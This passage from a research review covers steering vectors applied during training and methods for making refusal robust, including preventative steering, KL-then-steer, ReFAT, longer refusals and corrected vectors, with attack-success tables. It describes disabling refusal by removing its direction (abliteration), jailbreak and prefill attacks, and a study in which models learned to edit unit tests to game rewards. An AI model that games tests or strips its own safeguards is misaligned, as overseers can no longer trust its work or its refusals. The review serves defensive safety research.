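The vector may have mostly captured the style of the reference answers. If the models reason better in their own style, learning less of the new style would help. The gain disappeared when Chen and colleagues added the vector back at test time, as expected under compensation, because the vector then restores what the weights hadn't learned.

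### Preventative steering also changes refusal

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether preventative steering affects safety, since earlier work had mainly tested the trait itself and general ability. They fine-tuned three chat models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the matching vector at one layer. They tried strengths from 0 to 3 and removed the vector before each test.

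Steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench.

| Model | ASR, strength 0 | ASR, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the fall in ASR came at strengths up to 1.25, where every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. Llama's ASR reached a low of 14.5% at a strength of 2.25, then rose as steering increased further. The models still complied with some unsafe prompts from another benchmark, XSTest. For Qwen2.5-14B the compliance rate levelled off at around 40%, even though its HarmBench ASR was close to zero.

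The starting rates are high because a strength of 0 means ordinary fine-tuning on the trait data, and the hallucination data had evidently eroded refusal. Llama's ASR was 61% after training on hallucinated answers but only 8% after training on sycophantic ones. Tang and colleagues didn't run the safety tests on the original models, but Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured an ASR of 2.5% for the original Qwen2.5-14B chat model. Their requests came from a mix of HarmBench and another benchmark, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between 2.5% and 91.2% is very large. Preventative steering therefore mostly prevented damage from the fine-tuning, and there is no evidence that it made the models safer than they were originally.

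This could happen if the hallucination vector points partly away from refusal. The answers used to train the vector come from a model that responds confidently when it should admit ignorance, so the vector may make a model more willing to answer in general. If steering adds that willingness during fine-tuning, the weights would learn less of it. Measuring the vector's overlap with the refusal direction would help test this explanation.

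The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which differed across benchmarks. The figures below measure unsafe behaviour at strength 0 and then at strength 3.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | – | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 17% → 5% | Slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 67% → 61% | 42% → 59% |

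Each point comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes could easily be noise. The large drops with the hallucination vector are less likely to be noise because they appeared in all three models and at many strengths. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points in each series of tests and answers stayed coherent, so a developer checking only these two measures would not have noticed the change in refusal.

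### Removing refusal in order to strengthen it

Compensation can also strengthen a behaviour that developers want. If they suppress refusal while training a model to refuse, the model has to learn to refuse more strongly to produce the same answers. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) applies this idea by removing the refusal direction from the activations for harmful requests during some training steps, but not at test time.

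If the intervention removes a direction instead of adding a constant vector, the model can't compensate along that direction, because the intervention deletes whatever the weights add there. Suppose refusal is the sum of b, the part along the known direction, and c, the part produced in other ways. If training requires a total of 5, it has to raise c to 5 while b is removed. Once b returns, the total is b + 5, so refusal is stronger, but the model may also refuse too much. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, which removes the direction at random during training, found that removing it too often caused excessive false refusals.

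A model trained this way could still depend on one new direction to refuse, so Coalson and Hong repeat the process for up to ten rounds. In each round they find a direction whose removal disables refusal, remove it along with all earlier ones, and train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests anyway. They also train on harmless prompts with nothing removed, penalising any departure from the original model's predictions.

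The average attack success rate (ASR) across five models and six jailbreak methods fell to 1.6%, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other training defences. The difference from the best of these defences was not quite statistically significant. Llama 3 8B's average fell from 10.9% to 0.5%, but one jailbreak still worked 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. Llama 2 7B's compliance with 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 72% to 46%.

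Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 raised its ASR on direct requests only from 0% to 1%, which is the clearest evidence that the model had rebuilt refusal elsewhere. Coalson and Hong also trained a comparison model, removing only the latest direction in each round, which let it keep using the earlier ones. Removing all ten of that model's directions raised its ASR to 97%. The training was supervised and used refusals that the original models had written, so these results don't show what the same intervention would do during RLHF.

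Developers use concept ablation, the removal of a concept's direction during fine-tuning, to stop a model from learning an unwanted behaviour. But if the data strongly reward that behaviour, the model may learn another way to produce it. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning.

### Steering during reinforcement learning

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tried to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. They trained two small models on coding problems and let them edit the tests that checked their code. Without intervention, Phi-4-mini learned to cheat in 99.9% of its answers and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9%.

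Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences about taking or refusing illegitimate shortcuts, and removed it from the activations while the models wrote their training answers. This lowered the cheating rates after training to 72.3% and 53.4%. They think the effect was limited because the models could learn to cheat without using the blocked direction. It's unclear whether the direction was still blocked during the final test, so the figures don't show how much the models would cheat without the block.

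Using the shortcut score from the same direction to reduce the reward worked better than changing the activations. A successful hack normally earned 3.5 points. In the stronger version of this penalty, an answer whose shortcut score was one standard deviation above its group's average had its reward multiplied by about −0.46, so the same hack earned −1.6. Cheating fell to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and 15.1% in Llama. A general-purpose language model acting as a judge did nearly as well, at 31.6% and 23.6%.

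Steering during reinforcement learning can also make a model absorb the steered behaviour, which is the opposite of preventative steering's effect. In *VSPO* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang group that reversed harmful fine-tuning with one refusal) steer the model only while it writes answers, then update the unsteered model. The method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

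In the toy model, a model with b = 1 might write answers that score −2, 1 and 4 under three steering strengths. If the answer at 4 earns the highest reward, training makes the unsteered model more likely to write answers like it, and b rises toward 4. Training doesn't offset the vector, because the vector is off when the weights change. Similarly, in the subliminal learning experiments by Blank and colleagues, students trained without a vector picked up the shift from a steered teacher's outputs.

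Zhang and colleagues reward each answer for being correct and add a bonus proportional to the steering strength. In one test, they trained Qwen3-4B to explain its answers at an expert level. The score for its explanations rose from 26.3 to 64.3 on a 100-point scale, compared with 30.6 with ordinary GRPO and a language model rewarding the style. Accuracy also ended higher, at 75.4% compared with 63.5%. In another test, users' messages contained misleading claims about the answer, and steering helped raise accuracy from 23.6% to 64.2%. Steering probably helps by making rare behaviour more common in the training answers, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that appears in them.

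Two other methods use steering to help models solve reasoning problems. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) mixes steered and unsteered answers to give the model more varied attempts to learn from. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) trains a vector that reproduces the effect of a written hint and can still be used after training.

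### What would happen during RLHF or DPO?

None of these reinforcement learning experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences. Their rewards came mainly from checkable answers or unit tests, so the experiments provide little evidence about how steering would affect RLHF. The closest evidence on prompts is also about reward hacking. Anthropic cites work by Azarbal and colleagues (2025) in which inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning reduced reward hacking.

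The effect of steering during RLHF probably depends on when the vector is on. If it is on only while the model writes answers, training could reinforce the steered behaviour until the model produces it without the vector, as in VSPO. If the vector is also on during the update, changes to the weights could offset its effect. A vector that weakens refusal might then make the model refuse more once the vector is removed, provided the model still writes enough refusals during training for them to be reinforced.

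DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen copy, so researchers must also choose whether to steer the copy. In the simplified case with one pair of tokens and steering at the final activation, a vector adds a constant to the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the vector is on in both models, the constant cancels and training proceeds as usual. If it is on only in the model being trained, a vector toward the preferred answer widens that model's gap, and DPO counts the increase as already learned. The size of each update depends on σ(−z), where z is β times the increase in the gap relative to the frozen copy. Without steering, z starts at 0 and this factor is 0.5. A vector that raises z to 2 cuts the factor to 0.12, so the weights change more slowly. This still needs testing on whole answers and with vectors at earlier layers.

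## What training data keep a steered model safe and capable?

Training can protect a steered model, but mostly on the kinds of prompts in the training data. Training on ordinary questions helps the model keep answering well while a steering vector is applied, and training on harmful requests helps it keep refusing them. Researchers have gained useful protection from datasets ranging from 100 pairs of prompts to 200,000 conversations. Few of them varied the amount of data, so it is unclear how little would be enough.

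### How KL-then-steer works

A vector strong enough to make a model noticeably safer often makes its ordinary answers worse, because it produces activations that never occurred in training. Stickland and colleagues tried to fix this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat with steering vectors switched on. Their method, KL-then-steer, repeats these steps:

1. Choose a concept at random, such as crime or anger.
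2. Take 5 to 10 sentences about it, pair each with a sentence about a harmless concept such as tennis, and compute the difference-of-means vector.
3. Multiply the vector by a random strength, which can be positive or negative.
4. Add the result to the model's activations on ordinary prompts.
5. Adjust the weights so that the steered model's predictions move closer to those of the original model without steering.

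The prompts came from UltraChat, a large collection of general conversations. In 12.5% of batches, Stickland and colleagues left the vector out, so that the model would also keep working normally without steering. The loss, averaged over vectors and prompts, is:

loss = KL(steered model ‖ original unsteered model)

Suppose the original model starts its answer to a cooking question with "Boil" 90% of the time and "Place" 10% of the time, and a vector changes this to 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If training brings the steered model back to 85% and 15%, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

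The training target is the original model's own prediction, so nobody has to write new answers. In early trials, training on this target worked better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the original model's answers. A variant of PPO gave similar results but took about ten times as long. Stickland and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could be worth exploring, because a reward model need not penalise a change that improves the answer.

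### Why does the wanted effect survive?

KL-then-steer could in principle cancel the effect the developer wants, because a model that steering couldn't affect would have a loss of zero. This didn't happen in practice, and Stickland and colleagues credit the choice of prompts. The training prompts were general questions, which look very different from jailbreaks. The model learned to give its normal answers to ordinary questions despite the vector, while the vector kept its effect on jailbreaks.

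The method therefore depends on the training not generalising too far. If the data had included harmful requests, the model would probably have learned to ignore the vector on those too, which would have reduced the safety benefit. By the same reasoning, harmless prompts unlike anything in UltraChat probably get less protection from the vector.

The prompts may not be the whole explanation. Stickland and colleagues also steered the trained model against sycophancy, using harmless TruthfulQA questions in which the user suggests an answer, and the vector still worked. At a strength of 1, it cut the share of answers that followed the user's suggestion from 68% to 35%, compared with 71% to 41% in the original model. Accuracy under steering was also higher in the trained model, at 41% against 37%. The vector may have still worked because it differed from those used in training, which came from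 sentences about crime, anger and similar concepts.

### What did KL-then-steer gain?

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for jailbreak prompts and for prefilling, and the MT-Bench quality score out of ten.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak ASR | Prefill ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
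| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| KL-then-steer and DPO | 0 | 16.2% | 82% | 6.57 |
| KL-then-steer and DPO | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

At a strength of 0.75, both steered models had a prefill ASR of 74%, but the trained one scored higher on MT-Bench (5.17, compared with 4.67 for the original). That was still far below the unsteered score. A strength of 0.5 was a better compromise. The trained model lost only 0.20 points of quality when steered, compared with 0.48 for the original, and its jailbreak ASR was lower. The safety gain from steering was small for both models.

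To combine KL-then-steer with DPO, Stickland and colleagues trained a separate set of LoRA weights on preference pairs and added them to the KL-then-steer model, with no further training. When steered, the combined model had a jailbreak ASR of 13.5%, compared with 13.4% for steering a model trained with DPO alone. Adding KL-then-steer therefore didn't improve safety against jailbreaks, but it raised the MT-Bench score from 6.17 to 6.30.

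The paper's tables don't support its headline figure, that its best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks while keeping helpfulness almost unchanged. Jailbreak ASR fell from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of 33%, and a 44% reduction would require an ASR of about 11.4%. A version with a much smaller DPO update reached 10.6%, a reduction of 48%, but its MT-Bench score was only 6.10. The paper also reports a quality loss of 1.5%, which matches the MT-Bench score of 6.43 for the KL-then-steer model at a strength of 0.5, but that model's jailbreak ASR was only 13% below the original's.

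DPO accounts for most of the safety gain, and it needed far less data than KL-then-steer. Stickland and colleagues used 768 examples and about 50 minutes of training for DPO, compared with 200,000 conversations and about 12 hours for KL-then-steer. They conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning but doesn't replace it.

### Steering only suspicious prompts

A developer can also avoid side effects by steering only when a classifier flags the prompt. Stickland and colleagues tried Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model, and a linear classifier on the chat model's layer-20 activations. Llama Guard 2 classified every MT-Bench question as safe, so the KL-then-steer model scored 6.63, the same as without steering. The linear classifier wrongly flagged a fifth of the questions, and the model scored 6.59.

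Steering only the prompts that a classifier flagged also lost much of the safety benefit. Steering every prompt at 0.5 had lowered the jailbreak ASR from 20.4% to 17.7%. The ASR was 19.2% with Llama Guard 2 and 19.6% with the linear classifier, because they flagged only 70% and 67% of the prompts in the safety test, respectively. Some of the unflagged prompts were not clearly harmful, such as requests for crime fiction. A good classifier also makes KL-then-steer less useful, since the training then matters only for harmless prompts that the classifier flags by mistake.

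### Adding harmful requests to the data

KL-then-steer leaves harmful requests out of the training data because the vector is supposed to change how the model answers them. If the vector has nothing to do with safety, the developer wants those answers to stay the same, so the training data should include harmful requests. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included them when training with vectors for corrigibility.

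Their method, supervised transcoder replacement, swaps the MLP at the steering layer for a transcoder. This is a network that imitates the MLP but uses many more internal features, few of them active at a time. In an ordinary MLP, one concept can share coordinates with many others, so a push meant for one disturbs the rest. The wider network gives training a chance to separate them. Yu and colleagues trained the transcoder together with a practice vector, kept the rest of the model frozen, and minimised the sum of three losses:

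- With steering on, the model should prefer the corrigible answer to questions about being corrected or modified.
- With steering on, its predictions on harmful requests from the SALAD-Bench dataset should match those of the original unsteered model.
- With steering off, its predictions should match the original's on both of these sets and on general text from the Alpaca dataset.

The researchers then discarded the practice vector and used existing methods to build new ones with the transcoder's features. The table gives results for a vector optimised only for corrigibility, with no safety term. The ASR covers 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets that they kept out of training. The last three columns give the average probability of the corrigible answer.

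| Model | ASR, original unsteered | ASR, original steered | ASR, replacement steered | Corrigible, original unsteered | Corrigible, original steered | Corrigible, replacement steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.44% | 42.46% | 14.42% | 77.11% | 79.74% | 79.57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.92% | 34.97% | 12.91% | 73.15% | 82.02% | 84.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.16% | 20.37% | 15.36% | 76.71% | 74.10% | 84.73% |

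The replacement removed nearly all of the safety damage in both Gemma models and kept the intended effect. Difference-of-means vectors gave similar results, with the attack success rate for Gemma-3-4B falling from 45.85% to 14.49%.

Even without a steering vector, the Gemma-3-12B replacement gave the corrigible answer a probability of 78.19%, and the rise to that level was nearly half of its total gain. Yu and colleagues tested safety only on plain harmful requests, but steering often does much more damage when the request includes a jailbreak. They didn't measure false refusals, and they tested only one wanted behaviour, so a developer who wants to steer something else might need to train another transcoder.

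### Longer refusals

Another approach is to train refusals that survive when someone removes the refusal direction. Removing it disrupts refusal more than the accidental side effects of steering do, and a model that still refuses afterward may also refuse more reliably under milder disturbances.

Abliteration removes the refusal direction from a model's weights. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short stock refusals make models vulnerable to it because they leave a concentrated signal in the activations. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and the reason for it. They then trained three chat models on these refusals mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions, using plain SFT.

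The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused before and after the researchers removed its refusal direction. They recomputed the direction for every trained model.

| Model | Refusal, original | Refusal, trained on longer refusals | MMLU, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 47.5% → 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 65.6% → 65.0% |
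| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 60.9% → 59.6% |

This is a large gain for a small loss of general knowledge, though the models give longer answers and are slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't measure false refusals, which is a serious omission because a model that refuses every harmful question may also have started to refuse harmless ones.

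It is also unclear how much the length matters. The study has no comparison model trained on short refusals to the same requests, so some of the gain could come from extra safety training of any kind. The judge also counted safe answers as refusals, so a model that gave only the neutral overview could have passed.

Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more directions. As evidence, they show that removing the refusal direction leaves harmful and harmless prompts further apart in the trained models than in the originals. In Llama 2, however, the distance after removal was 61 in the trained model and 83 in the original, even though the original refused far less. Distance alone therefore can't explain why the trained models refuse more.

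### Refusals that start differently

The opening words may matter more than the length. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gives a simple argument for this.

 When a model trains on a refusal, the first word pushes its final activation by:

push = w_r − (average of all word vectors, weighted by the model's predictions)

Here w_r is the vector for the refusal's first word. Different first words push in different directions, but if every refusal starts with "I", w_r is always the same, so the pushes are nearly parallel and refusal becomes concentrated along one direction.

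Labunets measures this spread by stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by their squared size along the strongest direction. It is 1 when all the vectors are parallel. For the opening words, it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that use the most common opening. If 40 refusals all start with the same word, the stable rank is 1, and if they use eight openings five times each, it is 8. The spread is much smaller inside the model, where the refusal activations for real safety datasets had a stable rank of about 1 to 3.

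Labunets tested the idea by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words, then compared the versions at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and removing the refusal direction reduced refusal less.

The experiment deliberately trained the model to refuse harmless questions, so it can't show what drawbacks varied openings would have in practice. It also covers only one small model and the removal of a single direction. Labunets thinks varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence. But they might help explain why longer refusals succeed, because those begin with an overview of the topic, which varies from request to request.

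Labunets also compared released OLMo checkpoints from successive training stages. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusal much less in the SFT version than in the DPO version and later ones. Preference training may have made refusal more fragile, which would be worth testing, but this comparison doesn't show it because the stages used different data.

### Practising refusal without the refusal direction

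*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* gives a reason to expect that protection against steering and against jailbreaks might overlap. Four kinds of jailbreak all shifted activations away from refusal, and restoring the lost refusal component largely disabled them. The paper's method of removing the refusal direction during some training steps, called ReFAT, minimises this loss:

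loss = −p log P(refusal, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal, normal activations) − log P(helpful answer to a harmless request)

Here p is the probability that the method removes the direction when a request is harmful. Because the weights keep changing, the method recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The training data were 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 examples from XSTest, including harmless questions that sound dangerous.

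The study also trained models on the same data without removing the direction, a comparison missing from the work on longer refusals. The table also covers GCG, an attack that uses an optimised string.

| Model | Training | ASR, direction removed | ASR, GCG | XSTest questions answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 53.3% | 27.1% | 97.2% | 65.9% |
| | Refusals only | 50.8% | 28.3% | 96.4% | 65.0% |
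| | ReFAT | 10.4% | 13.3% | 97.6% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 85.6% | 63.5% | 92.4% | 58.9% |
| | Refusals only | 70.0% | 57.5% | 88.4% | 58.2% |
| | ReFAT | 21.1% | 16.6% | 88.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 7B | None | 92.8% | 61.4% | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| | Refusals only | 44.2% | 54.7% | 88.4% | 52.4% |
| | ReFAT | 18.8% | 11.6% | 88.7% | 52.4% |

Ordinary refusal training, which only adds examples of refusals, hardly lowered Llama's attack success rate after the refusal direction was removed, but it halved Gemma's. ReFAT lowered the rate much more in all three models and caused no more false refusals than ordinary refusal training. This is the best evidence on false refusals among these methods, but the test was easier because its 100 questions came from the same benchmark as the 150 training examples.

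The remaining failures again suggest gaps in the data. Some attacks still worked when they led the model to answer in another language or an unusual dialect. The harmless instructions used to compute the direction contained little of either, and the paper recommends using more varied instructions.

ReFAT may also protect mainly against the particular direction that it removes. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, make this objection and propose reducing the signal that reveals a refusal direction in the first place. Their training lowers:

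separation = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score)² / (variance of harmful scores + variance of harmless scores)

A score is an activation's component along the refusal direction. If the two groups' scores have means of 6 and 2 and variances of 1, the separation is 8. Moving the means to 4.2 and 3.8 lowers it to 0.08. Other parts of the loss preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests, so refusal has to depend on something other than this direction. On a combined score for safety and answer quality, this method ranked first on average in all eight models tested, ahead of six other defences including ReFAT. Researchers can also hide the signal by editing the weights directly instead of training. When Truong (2026) did this in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, refusal after the direction was removed improved by only 2.16 points in Llama-3-8B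 and 14.70 in Gemma-2-9B.

### Matching activations on disguised requests

Activation consistency training teaches a model to process a disguised harmful request the way it processes the plain version. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) applied it to five reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. For each model, they used about 100 pairs of a plain harmful request and its jailbreak version, plus 100 ordinary instructions.

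The two versions of a request share no wording, but both end with the same few formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. At those tokens, training minimises:

loss = sum over layers and tokens of ‖activation on the jailbreak − original model's activation on the plain request‖²

Applying the same loss to ordinary, undisguised instructions keeps the model close to its normal behaviour. In the threshold picture, a jailbreak lowers the harmfulness score and this training raises it again. The training needs no written refusals because the original model already refuses most of the plain requests.

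Shah and colleagues compared this with SFT on the same pairs, which teaches the model to answer the jailbreak as it would answer the plain request. They tested both methods by using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, SFT | ASR, activation training | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, SFT | MMLU, activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
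| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 80.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15.3% | 0% | 75.9% | 73.5% | 70.1% |

Activation training was as safe as SFT or safer in every model, but it lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, more than any of the refusal methods above. GPT-OSS-20B was no safer with activation training than with SFT, despite this loss. Shah and colleagues give false-refusal figures only for steering, so the figures don't show whether the training itself makes models refuse harmless requests.

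The protection extended to the models' written reasoning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the activation-trained models' reasoning with reasoning that favoured a harmful answer, all five models still refused at least 98% of the time. Most of the SFT models lost much of their protection in this test. Activation training probably protects better here because it acts at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning begins.

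### Does protective training block wanted steering?

None of the protective methods has made a model immune to all steering. Sycophancy vectors still worked after KL-then-steer, and corrigibility vectors still worked on the transcoder replacement. Of the methods covered here, only these two train with steering vectors and then test whether a developer can still use one.

Shah and colleagues also derived a steering vector from activation consistency training by averaging the difference between the trained and original models' activations. Adding it to the original Qwen3-8B raised refusal of jailbreaks to 61% at a strength of 5, with no false refusals, and to 100% at a strength of 10, with 21% false refusals. A developer might therefore get part of the protection without retraining. But the smaller Qwen3-1.7B refused 56% of harmless prompts at the strength that worked best, and results for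 the other three models were partial.

Applying the same vector in reverse, to steer away from refusal, at a strength of 10 cut the trained Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 96% to about 1%, but the trained Gemma still refused 98% of the time at that strength. A model protected against hostile prompts may therefore still be vulnerable to steering away from refusal.

Methods that protect refusal from removal of its direction could also make refusal harder to steer. Developers often weaken the refusal direction to reduce false refusals, and this should have less effect on a model trained with ReFAT or longer refusals. The method of Brugere and colleagues might be a bigger problem, because it shrinks the difference from which developers build refusal vectors. These are predictions, since the studies tested attacks on refusal and not useful steering. There is less reason to expect problems with vectors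 unrelated to refusal, such as one for brevity.

### How much compensating data is enough?

The minimum amount of training data needed can't be determined from the amounts used so far. Activation consistency training used about 100 harmful pairs, ReFAT used 5,000 harmful requests and KL-then-steer used 200,000 conversations, but the amount of information in each example differs between methods. An SFT example specifies one correct token at each position. KL-then-steer specifies a probability for every possible token, and activation consistency training specifies thousands of numbers at every layer.

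Brugere and colleagues compared datasets for one method. They used sets of 1,627, 5,056 and 50,050 harmful requests, making the middle set by adding paraphrases and translations to the smallest. Their search favoured the middle set, combined with ordinary Alpaca instructions, over the largest. It also favoured Alpaca over harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. This suggests that variety can matter more than quantity, although the largest set also came from a different source.

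The kind of general data also matters. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering, replaying Alpaca examples failed to preserve refusal. In the edited models of Glass and colleagues, refusal may have been restored by training data that contained only about 0.1% refusals. But KL-then-steer used only ordinary conversations, and the jailbreak attack success rate without steering barely changed, at 20.4% compared with 20.3%. One likely reason is that it trained the model to match its own original predictions, which changes the model less than training it to imitate answers from elsewhere.

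Leaving some batches unsteered during training seems to help too. A KL-then-steer model trained with the vector off in 12.5% of batches scored 6.63 on MT-Bench without steering, compared with 6.44 for one trained with the vector always on. Stickland and colleagues also trained a model with vectors for a wider range of concepts, and it scored 6.49. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so these differences could be noise, and they don't show how either choice affects safety under steering.

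Training on harmless questions that sound dangerous is the most obvious way to limit false refusals, but there is little evidence that it works. ReFAT's training data included 150 XSTest examples. The method caused little false refusal in Llama and Gemma, but Mistral answered 4 percentage points fewer of the test questions. The study included no version trained without those examples, so their contribution is unknown.

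## Can the steering vector be corrected instead of the model?

Correcting a steering vector can undo most of its damage to refusal without changing the model's weights. In the most thorough test so far, corrected vectors brought attack success rates (ASR) close to or below the unsteered level and mostly kept their intended effect. A developer can also limit when a vector acts, but these methods have more side effects than their first tests suggested.

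### Searching for a direction to remove

The obvious correction is to subtract whatever the vector shares with the known refusal direction, but this had little effect when Li, Fastowski and colleagues tried it. Two members of that group, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead used optimisation to find the direction to remove. For a steering vector v and a direction r of length 1, the corrected vector is:

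v* = v − r(rᵀv)

They then stretch v* back to the length of v. For the brevity vector from the first example, v = (2, −1, 2), and r = (0, 1, 0), the component rᵀv is −1. Removing it leaves v* = (2, 0, 2), and stretching that to length 3 gives about (2.1, 0, 2.1).

The search starts from a random r and adjusts it using three measures of the model's next-token predictions:

- **Safety loss.** On harmful requests, this measures how much less likely the corrected vector makes words typical of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry", than they are in the unsteered model. It covers the first four tokens of the answer.
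- **Lost effect.** On prompts about the target behaviour, this is the KL divergence between predictions under the corrected vector and under the original one, over 16 tokens.
- **False refusal.** On harmless requests that sound dangerous, this measures how much more likely the corrected vector makes refusal words than they are in the unsteered model.

In the safety loss, each refusal word contributes p × ln(p/q), where p is its probability without steering and q is its probability with the corrected vector. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, the contribution is 0.55. If q is 0.9, the contribution is −0.09, so the search can lower the loss by making the model refuse more than it did without steering.

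The goal is the lowest safety loss that keeps the other two measures within set limits. The limit for false refusal is zero. Fixed weights for the three measures would need tuning for every vector, so Li and Kasneci use primal-dual updates, which adjust the weights during the search. Each step changes r to reduce:

safety loss + λ₁(lost effect − limit₁) + λ₂(false refusal − limit₂)

After the step, each λ rises if its measure is over the limit and falls if the measure is under it, but never below zero. If the search keeps exceeding a limit, the weight on that limit keeps growing.

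The data consisted of 1,844 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones, and 800 or 900 prompts for each behaviour. Some harmful requests were plain and others used one of three jailbreak templates. Correcting one vector took 90 to 120 minutes on a single data-centre GPU.

### How well did the corrected vectors work?

Li and Kasneci corrected vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, then tested them on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average ASR at a strength of 1, with the worst combination of behaviour and attack in brackets.

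| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The correction also worked against three automated attacks that were not part of the search. On Qwen-14B at a strength of 1.5, the original vectors raised the success rate of one of these attacks, AutoDAN, by 47.7 percentage points, while the corrected vectors raised it by 1.4 points.

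The paper reports that, averaged over the three behaviours, no attack's success rate ended up more than five points above the unsteered level. But with the corrigibility vector on Llama at a strength of 1.5, an attack that dictates the answer's opening still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering. The original vector had added 47.2 points, so the correction helped a lot, but it evidently didn't fully work at three times the strength used in the search.

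The corrected vectors produced an average of 105% of the original change in behaviour on Qwen-7B, 88% on Qwen-14B and 113% on Llama, as scored by a judge model. On Qwen-14B, the figure was about 75% when steering toward the behaviour. Li and Kasneci suggest that values above 100% mean the harmful and useful parts of a vector partly counteract each other. Stretching could also explain these values, because it lengthens what remains after the removal.

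A developer can gain more safety by loosening the limit on how much of the steering effect can be lost. With the power-seeking vector on Qwen-14B, a tight limit left the ASR 2.7 points below the unsteered level and kept 1.52 points of the original 1.64-point rise in the behaviour score. A limit ten times looser lowered the ASR by only another 1.3 points and shrank the rise in the behaviour score to 0.65 points.

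The corrected vectors had little effect on false refusals. On XSTest's harmless questions, none raised the rate more than 3.2 points above the unsteered level. However, the original corrigibility vector had lowered Llama's false refusals by 5.6 points, while the corrected one lowered them by only 1.8, a trade-off that the threshold picture predicts.

The limits were essential. Without the limit on false refusal, the corrected corrigibility vector raised Llama's false refusals by 13.2 points. With neither limit, it raised them by 50.4 points, and the model refused so much that its corrigibility score fell well below the unsteered level.

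### Why isn't removing the refusal direction enough?

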